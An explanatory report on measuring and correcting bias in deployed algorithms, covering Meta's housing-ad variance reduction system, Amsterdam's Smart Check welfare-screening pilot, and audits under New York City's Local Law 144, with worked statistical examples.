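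Each audience came from public voter records in North Carolina and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of viewers, so for the race tests the researchers took Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, which let them infer a viewer's race from location.

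In all 18 pairs of adverts, the variance by race was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 pairs, the VRS advert had a variance below 5%. The VRS had less to correct for sex, because 15 of the 18 uncorrected adverts already had a variance below 5%.

These figures depend on an eligible ratio that only Meta can calculate. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the corrected adverts, which gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This is partly circular, because corrected adverts with similar delivery ratios will always be close to their own average, even if the system has skewed them all away from the true eligible ratio. The comparison therefore favours corrected adverts over uncorrected ones.

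The hair product results show how much the baseline matters. About 60% to 65% of impressions for the uncorrected adverts went to Black users, compared with 43% to 44% for the adverts labelled as housing. With only two groups, the variance is the distance between the share of an advert's impressions that went to Black users and the baseline.

| Assumed eligible ratio for Black users | Variance without the VRS | Variance with the VRS |
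|---|---|---|
| 42% (the researchers' estimate) | 18% to 23% | 1% to 2% |
| 50% (the split in the uploaded list) | 10% to 15% | 6% to 7% |

The correction helps under either assumption, but much less under the second. Another source supports the researchers' estimate of the baseline. After an advertiser uploads a list of people, Meta reports roughly how many of them have accounts. By this count the audiences were 43% Black and 45% male, within about a point of the averages. The check is approximate because Meta gives these numbers as ranges, and it does not include how many adverts each person saw in the previous month. But it makes a large error in the baseline unlikely.

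The adverts were also all small and ran in one state, so the results cannot show whether Meta corrected large campaigns. The two adverts in each pair went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other, but competition from other advertisers may then have differed too. The researchers measured the effect of the housing label, and only inferred from public statements that the label switches on the VRS.

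### Employment and credit adverts

Meta also extended the system to adverts that the settlement did not cover. In October 2023, Meta's vice president of civil rights announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that the system now applied to American employment and credit adverts.

Imana and colleagues found that the correction had much less effect on employment and credit adverts. When they labelled the hair product advert as employment or credit, between 55% and 60% of impressions went to Black users, which is closer to the uncorrected result than to the 43% to 44% under the housing label. The variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one product on three audiences, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference from the housing label is large and is consistent with Meta having no binding target for employment or credit. An organisation that announces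 the same correction for several products should publish the results for each.

### Fewer people for the same money

The correction reduced the number of people the adverts reached by 9.82% on average across the 36 pairs, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are largely the same effect, because reaching 10% fewer people on a fixed budget costs about 11% more per person. Advertisers cannot see this, because Meta does not report the adjustments or what they cost.

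For the hair product, Imana and colleagues looked at each group separately across six pairs of adverts. In four pairs, the corrected advert reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, it reached substantially fewer people in one group without a matching gain in the other. This is levelling down in a live system, and the four pairs go further than the definition requires because the group with less exposure also lost some.

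Six small pairs cannot show how common this is. Missing an advert for a hair product does little harm, but the mechanism would be the same for an advert for a flat. The settlement did not require the total number of impressions to stay the same, so the system could meet its targets by withholding adverts from the better-served group. Imana and colleagues recommend adding such a requirement, or having Meta share the cost with advertisers.

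Some extra cost may be unavoidable. If other advertisers compete harder for one group, showing a housing advert to more of its members will cost more under any method. To find out whether the VRS cost more than necessary, the researchers compared it with a much simpler correction.

### Splitting the budget

In the simpler version, the researchers split the $20 into four $5 budgets and ran separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS, again in 36 experiments. In the great majority of these, the split budget reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women, at a lower cost per person.

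This result weakens the argument that fairer delivery must mean fewer viewers, but budget-splitting is not yet a complete replacement. Equal budgets reach fewer people in the group with higher advertising prices. If reaching 1,000 people costs $10 in one group and $12.50 in another, $5 reaches 500 people in the first and 400 in the second. The number of campaigns also grows quickly as more characteristics are added, and a small landlord's budget might not cover them all.

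Most advertisers could not split their budgets by race and sex themselves. They rarely know the race of the people they want to reach, and Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (updated in May 2026) bars housing advertisers from selecting an audience by gender or postal code. Meta could split the budget for them using the race estimates it already makes. That would mean openly allocating money by race and sex, which could bring its own legal challenge, much as group thresholds do in hiring. The method would at least be easy to explain, because an advertiser could see each group's share of the budget and how many people that share reached, neither of which the VRS shows.

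### After court oversight ended

The settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026. As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, listed no attempt to shorten or extend the term. Meta's duty to run the VRS, the reviewer's checks and the court's power to enforce the agreement applied only during that term.

The government's promise not to sue over the same matters had the same limit. It permanently gave up its claims about Meta's conduct before the settlement, but it could still bring a new case under the Fair Housing Act about later conduct.

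It is unclear whether Meta has kept the VRS running since June 2026. A month before the term ended, Meta's rules still prevented housing advertisers from choosing an audience by age, gender or postal code. Those restrictions date from an earlier settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. They do not affect how the auction picks viewers from the remaining audience, so they are not evidence that the VRS is still operating, and the rules do not mention it. Austin promised in the post to publish the reviewer's reports as they appeared, but the post was last updated in December 2023.

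Outsiders can still test the system without Meta's cooperation. Repeating the race comparison for the hair product on three audiences would cost $120, for six adverts at $20 each. If the adverts labelled as housing now reached about the same share of Black users as the unlabelled ones, that would be strong evidence that Meta had switched the correction off or weakened it.

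## Amsterdam's live trial of a corrected welfare-screening model

Amsterdam tested a corrected model on real welfare applications before deciding whether to adopt it, whereas Meta corrected a system that was already running. The Amsterdam model, Smart Check, did much the same job as the one in the invented benefits office. The city began designing it in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal broke, and wanted to prove that a fair system was possible. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

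*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of public-sector AI in operation are rare. Smart Check is an exception because the city gave journalists its code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the newsroom therefore sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

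### Fifteen inputs and a threshold

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

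Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so staff could see how each input affected the score. It used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, but in practice they flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

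### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports calculated these results for the first model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures. The fourth, the false discovery rate, was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that flags on them were more often wrong.

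Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group that did not need investigating. The rest, 59.7% of the non-Dutch cases and 47.0% of the Dutch ones, were labelled "worth investigating". Both figures are similar to the proportions in the training data and far above 7%, so the table does not show how often the model would flag ordinary applicants.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of groundless investigations evenly across groups. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also more practical because the city can calculate it from the flagged cases and the size of each group, without knowing the truth about everyone else.

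Its weakness is that two groups can have equal shares but different risks of a false positive. If the share for non-Dutch applicants had fallen to 13.70%, their false positive rate would still have been 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants. Lawyers and data scientists are also often unsure how far such statistics match the legal test for discrimination, according to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026).

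The city also tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

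### The correction and the pilot

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality, using the technique from the benchmark studies. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases not worth investigating.

The correction nearly removed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants in the existing data. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

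The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. One employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

The biases were now reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The number of investigations mostly rose, but the chance of an investigation finding a problem hardly changed.

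The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to a project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The drop in false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, because more investigations with the same success rate mean more false positives. The summary may refer to the proportion of flags that were wrong, which the pilot set out to reduce and which may have fallen slightly.

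### What the city could not compare

During the pilot, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no comparison group. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications. Both accounts could be true, because the Algorithm Register suggests that staff handled every application, but only after the model had labelled it, and did not separately decide which ones they would have flagged.

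Nobody can therefore say whether caseworkers would have done better with the same applicants. Their earlier errors had also fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The model's 22% gap between women and men was an improvement only if the caseworkers' gap would have been larger that summer. The rise in investigations is also hard to attribute to the model, since more of that summer's applications may have contained errors.

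### Why the results may have changed

The best explanation for the extra investigations is that the threshold was too low. Suppose that half the training cases but only 7% of real applications are worth investigating, and that the cases are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying by the real odds of 7 to 93 gives about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with a real probability of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

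Lighthouse Reports argues that the city could easily have raised the threshold, but that the threshold would not explain the reversed bias. The city could have checked this by recalculating the false positive shares at 0.7 or 0.9. That would have required no new investigations, because investigators had already examined every applicant who scored above 0.56.

The applicants may also have changed. The city had tested the model on applications more than a year old, and the weights reflected the nationalities and labels in even older investigations. Comparing the 15 inputs across the two periods would show whether the applicants differed, though not whether the difference caused the bias.

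The measured gap between women and men could reverse even if the model and the applicants stayed the same, because employees' judgement decides which flags count as wrong, as it does at DWP. If the pilot's investigators cleared women more readily than the earlier experts had, the model would appear more biased against women. Giving both groups of reviewers the same files, without names or scores, would test this.

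Some of the change may be due to small numbers. Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% figure without a margin of error. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men, the 95% interval would run from 20% fewer wrong flags for women than for men to 88% more, so the gap could easily be chance. At the same ratio, the pilot would need a little over 300 wrong flags before chance became an unlikely explanation. A model with too low a threshold for flagging people could have produced that many.

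### Whether one measure had to get worse

After the reweighing, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. When base rates differ, a theorem shows that an imperfect model cannot close every gap at once. The theorem does not show that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, which is Lighthouse Reports' basis for presenting the wider gap as mathematically guaranteed.

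Suppose a more accurate model flags 500 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 140 of them wrongly, and 360 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 110 of them wrongly. With the same base rates as before, every gap is smaller.

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 14.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 14.0 points |
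| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 2.6 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

The trade-off in Amsterdam has a simpler cause. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, and removing wrong flags from the non-Dutch group made them even more so. If that group's false positive share had fallen to 13.70% and nothing else had changed, the gap in false discovery rates would have grown from 6.3 points to 11.7.

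Conflict between measures also cannot explain the pilot's results. A single measure, the false positive share, changed direction there, and the theorem does not predict how any one measure will behave with new applicants.

### Limits of the shared data

The officials gave Lighthouse Reports counts of right and wrong predictions for eight demographic splits, such as men versus women. The counts covered the training and test data, the earlier applications and the pilot, with the model before and after reweighing. They did not cover combinations such as women with a migration background, so bias against such a group could have gone unnoticed. The journalists also had to trust the officials' numbers, though they saw no sign of tampering.

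More seriously, the city could not fully reproduce its own analysis. When officials reran it, they could not recreate the original split between training and test data. If some training cases ended up in the test set, the model would look better than it was. The new figures for the reweighed model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding would explain, although they supported the same conclusions. The pilot results are stronger evidence because they do not depend on that split.

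### Objections from residents

From late 2021, the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The developers removed age and other inputs in response to the council's criticism, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the project. It objected to the lack of democratic control and thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure roughly fits the city's own, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and more than half of investigations found nothing.

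Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved it because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. But even a perfectly balanced model would not have resolved the objection about proportionality. The city council had even less say, as its members heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was originally due to start.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project in November 2023. He argued that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment, and asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amnesty International wants a ban on all government risk-profiling algorithms, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*.

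Surveys suggest that officials should ask benefit recipients directly how much they trust AI. In American and British research described by the Max Planck Society, people who did not receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

### Withdrawal as a result

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure it could prevent discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

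This can reasonably be counted as a success of staged testing. The city tested the model on past applications, corrected it, tried it on a limited number of live ones and stopped when the results were poor. Without the pilot, it might have launched the model, which had passed its bias tests. Some applicants still went through investigations that a better threshold would have prevented.

The success was only partial because the city returned to screening by caseworkers, which it had also found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to the old process was itself a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but repeatedly postponed it.

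### Comparison groups and stopping rules

The city could have kept a comparison group without investigating more people by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers and the other half to the model, without telling investigators which had flagged a case. It would have been safer to first repeat the earlier exercise with the corrected model. Caseworkers would have screened new applications as usual while the model scored them in the background, and experts would have checked its flags without consequences for the applicants. Experts may learn less from a file than from a full investigation, but they might have spotted the reversed bias before the model affected anyone.

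A pilot also has to be large enough to detect bias. If a model wrongly flags 5.5% of women and 4.5% of men, a city needs about 7,400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,600 applications every three months, reaching that number would take more than two years. De Koning wanted another 12 months, which would not have been enough on these assumptions. Comparing the model's gap with the caseworkers' would take even longer.

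No pilot can provide the certainty that Amsterdam demanded, so a stopping rule needs a stated tolerance. A city might decide in advance to withdraw the model if the whole 95% interval for the ratio of wrong flags between two groups is above 1.25, and to adopt it only if the whole interval is below 1.25. In the invented example with 80 wrong flags, the interval runs from 0.80 to 1.88, which meets neither condition. The rule therefore needs a maximum number of applications, after which the city withdraws the model if the result is still inconclusive. The rule should also fix how often staff check the results, because each check adds a chance of stopping the trial over a random fluctuation.

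The number of flags can give a much earlier warning, because the city can count them before investigations finish. At the caseworkers' rate of 7%, the first 400 applications should produce about 28 flags. If the model produced 60, the city could pause within weeks and correct the threshold, provided it had named someone with the authority to do so.

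## Audits by outsiders and audits required by law

Amsterdam let journalists examine its model, but few organisations invite such scrutiny. An audit checks a system, or the way an organisation uses it, against a stated standard. An auditor's level of access largely determines what they can discover.

### What an auditor can see

Suppose a company sells software that picks which job applicants get an interview. An outsider can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the results. This shows whether the name affects the results, but not how many real applicants lose an interview because of it. The researchers who bought test adverts from Meta used a similar method.

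An auditor who receives the company's records can count real decisions, but must trust that the records are complete. Suppose the software selected 50 of 100 men in each half of the year, and 30 of 100 women in the first half and 48 of 100 in the second. Over the whole year, women's selection rate is 78% of men's, but an auditor given only the second half's records would calculate 96%. The reviewer of Meta's housing adverts also had to trust the company's data, because Meta supplied the totals.

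An auditor with full access to the model, its training data and internal records could find the missing months, and perhaps why the results changed. But full access often comes with a duty of secrecy, as it did for the watchdog that looked into DWP's model.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known outside audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services that classified a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

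Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies not named in the first audit. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
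| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and all three did better than the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. It is unclear how much of this difference was due to the publicity, because nobody had measured those two the first time. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% then, it would have improved by about 19 percentage points without being named, as much as Microsoft did. The named companies may also have already been preparing better versions, and they knew which kind of test to expect. Still, all three made large improvements within months, so the audit probably had some influence, and it certainly exposed a gap that was not visible in their overall accuracy figures.

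Buolamwini and Gebru could run this audit because the companies sold their services to anyone. A job applicant usually can't buy access to an employer's screening software, so New York City tried to make employers publish audits instead.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion in the city. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers a tool if it uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or recommendation that will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, an output does this if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

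An employer covered by the law has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.
- At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city about it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

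The notice must also let candidates request an alternative process, but *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that the employer need not grant the request unless another law requires it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The law puts all these duties on the deployer, although most employers lease their tools from a developer. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool.

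### Working out an impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Each ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. These three rows come from a sample audit in the city's rules.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
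| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence that the selection method disadvantages that group. The method can still be lawful if the employer can justify it, and meeting the 80% threshold does not guarantee that a method is lawful.

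The rule works badly for small groups. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. Even a tool that gave everyone a 50% chance of selection would select six or fewer people from a group of 17 about one time in six. That group's ratio would then be below 0.8 when compared with a group selected at exactly 50%.

In the sample audit, Black men pass with a ratio of 0.81, even though a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time, without adjusting for the number of groups compared. The 17 women fail, but a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance about 37% of the time. An auditor should therefore report a margin of error with each ratio, which the city's rules do not require.

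The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 women are 0.7% of the sample, so the auditor could drop the only ratio below 0.8. This avoids a misleading number but also leaves small groups out of the results. Pooling several years of data might have given a more reliable ratio.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, women are selected at a third of the rate of men.

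### Few employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and then wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
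|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about other work, such as warehouse jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

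Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or it may be withholding a bad result. Some employers may also have sent their notices privately or hidden the documents in an obscure part of their websites. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

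Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. For example, the law covers an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight, a work sample 35% and a cover letter 25%. Another employer could use the same software but swap the first two weights, and it would not be covered. Applicants can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

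Publishing a bad result is also risky. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for noncompliance at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### Gaps inside the published audits

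For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding of only nine such ratios out of 386. Those 386 ratios came from just 13 distinct reports, and nine low ratios scattered at random among 13 reports would affect about half of them. Anyone who quotes either figure should say whether it counts ratios or audits.

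Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and assesses another 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the true ratio could be as low as 0.75, if the tool rejected them all, or as high as 1.08, if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure assumes the worst case for each group in turn, which is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, it fell to 28%.

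The data in an audit may also have little to do with the employer that posted it. The rules allow auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so readers often cannot tell how much came from that employer. When there are too few records, auditors may use test data. About 16% of the reports did so, and some of these used scores from a random number generator, which will show no bias however biased the tool is.

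According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules leave auditors to decide how to access a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may even exclude particular time periods if they disclose this.

### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has mostly waited for complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they do not know about. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State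 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems. The companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the department's checking was weak, but not how many employers failed to post a required audit.

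The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is unconvincing because it had barely looked for any. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to search for violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to search for such violations, but the Comptroller concluded that it did.

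In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff, a new research division and a particular interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes make inspections more likely, but inspectors will still have to establish how much weight each employer gives its tool. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change the duties of other employers.

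Since January 2026, Illinois law has instead required employers to give notice of AI use and banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A ban deals with the harm directly, but someone still has to measure the harm to enforce it.

### Registers and model documentation

Many governments try to reduce opacity by listing their systems in a public algorithm register. This tells people that a system exists, which helps because people are often unaware that AI affects them, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in Britain. But the register's contents depend on what each public body chooses to report and on whether someone keeps them up to date.

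Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives a misleading account of what happened. The city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after ending the project. The entry is marked "out of use", but its start date is blank and it omits the pilot's results and the reason for withdrawal. It still contains pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do, so a reader would conclude that the city had abandoned a fair and effective system.

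New York City reported a record number of algorithmic tools in March 2026, but still had no complete inventory. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the State Comptroller found that the city relied on its agencies to report their own tools. The city was due to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess the tools and handle public complaints, but by September it had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

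Developers make their own disclosures in model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, training, test results and limitations. In *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Deployers most need the limitations and evaluation sections when deciding whether a model is safe to use. Downloads rose moderately after detailed cards were added to 42 models, which suggests that users notice documentation, but not that they make safer choices because of it.

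New York's hiring audits were no easier to use. When the Cornell students failed to find a document, they had clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, and only 31% of the records they thought might be audit reports were. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it.

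Disclosure helped more when specialists used it. The Comptroller could check the department's work only because researchers had found and listed the published audits. The researchers had to work quickly, since some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive of dated audits in a standard format, which would make finding and listing them much easier.

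### Whether the law should require audits

The main argument for mandatory audits is that few employers would publish such figures voluntarily. Local Law 144 made at least 116 audits public, though they were flawed. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is making employers measure their results and reconsider whether they need the tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That is an improvement only if the people who replaced the tools are less biased, and the law doesn't require audits of human decisions.

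No one knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Researchers would need comparable results from the same employers over several years, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. An employer may have stopped using a tool, stopped publishing or put the new report somewhere else.

The law's scope is the easiest fault to fix. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would remove the incentive to describe the tool as a minor factor. Employers whose staff really do ignore the score would have to pay for an audit too, but an employer without an audit would then either be using no such tool or be breaking the law. The required tests also leave out age and disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*,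 Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the law's choice of groups, its metrics and the reliability of the data as weaknesses. They work for an auditing firm that has built software for complying with the law.

The auditor's independence is harder to secure. The rules exclude anyone who helped to develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be rehired next year. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that marked tools as having "passed" various standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

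Experimental evidence from pollution auditing suggests that changing how auditors are paid helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. The result also may not carry over fully to bias audits, because an impact ratio is easier to manipulate through the choice of data than a chimney reading is. A city could still copy the arrangement by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

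Employers would also publish more bad results if doing so did not invite lawsuits. A permanent exemption from liability would deny compensation to the people the tool harmed. It might be better to bar plaintiffs from using the published audit as evidence for a few months while the employer corrects the tool, without limiting their other evidence or claims.

Applicants gain little from the current law. It preserves their right to sue under other laws, but gives them no right to sue an employer for failing to publish an audit. Even if a correct audit finds a ratio of 0.6, the employer does not have to reconsider anyone the tool rejected. Proposed state bills would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

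## What organisations did after harm: incident records and case reports

An audit can expose a harm without obliging anyone to repair it. To find out what happens after a harm, Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents Monitor, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs. For each entry, a language model, GPT-5-mini, read one news article and listed any actions that followed the incident. It found actions in 6,902 entries, nine of which dropped out because of a formatting fault. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response.

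The list extends the MIT taxonomy of recommended measures, which covers steps an organisation can plan. The nine added types include lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation and denial. Denial is not a mitigation, and the researchers keep it separate because it can delay the other responses.

| Reported response | Examples | Share of entries, from the lowest database to the highest |
|---|---|---|
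| Legal or regulatory action | Lawsuits, prosecutions, fines, official orders | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation | Analysis of causes, internal reviews | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restriction of the system | Disabling a feature, pausing use in one country | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Financial or market measures | Compensation, settlements, removal from an app store | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Denial | Public rejection of responsibility | 3.3% to 4.4% |

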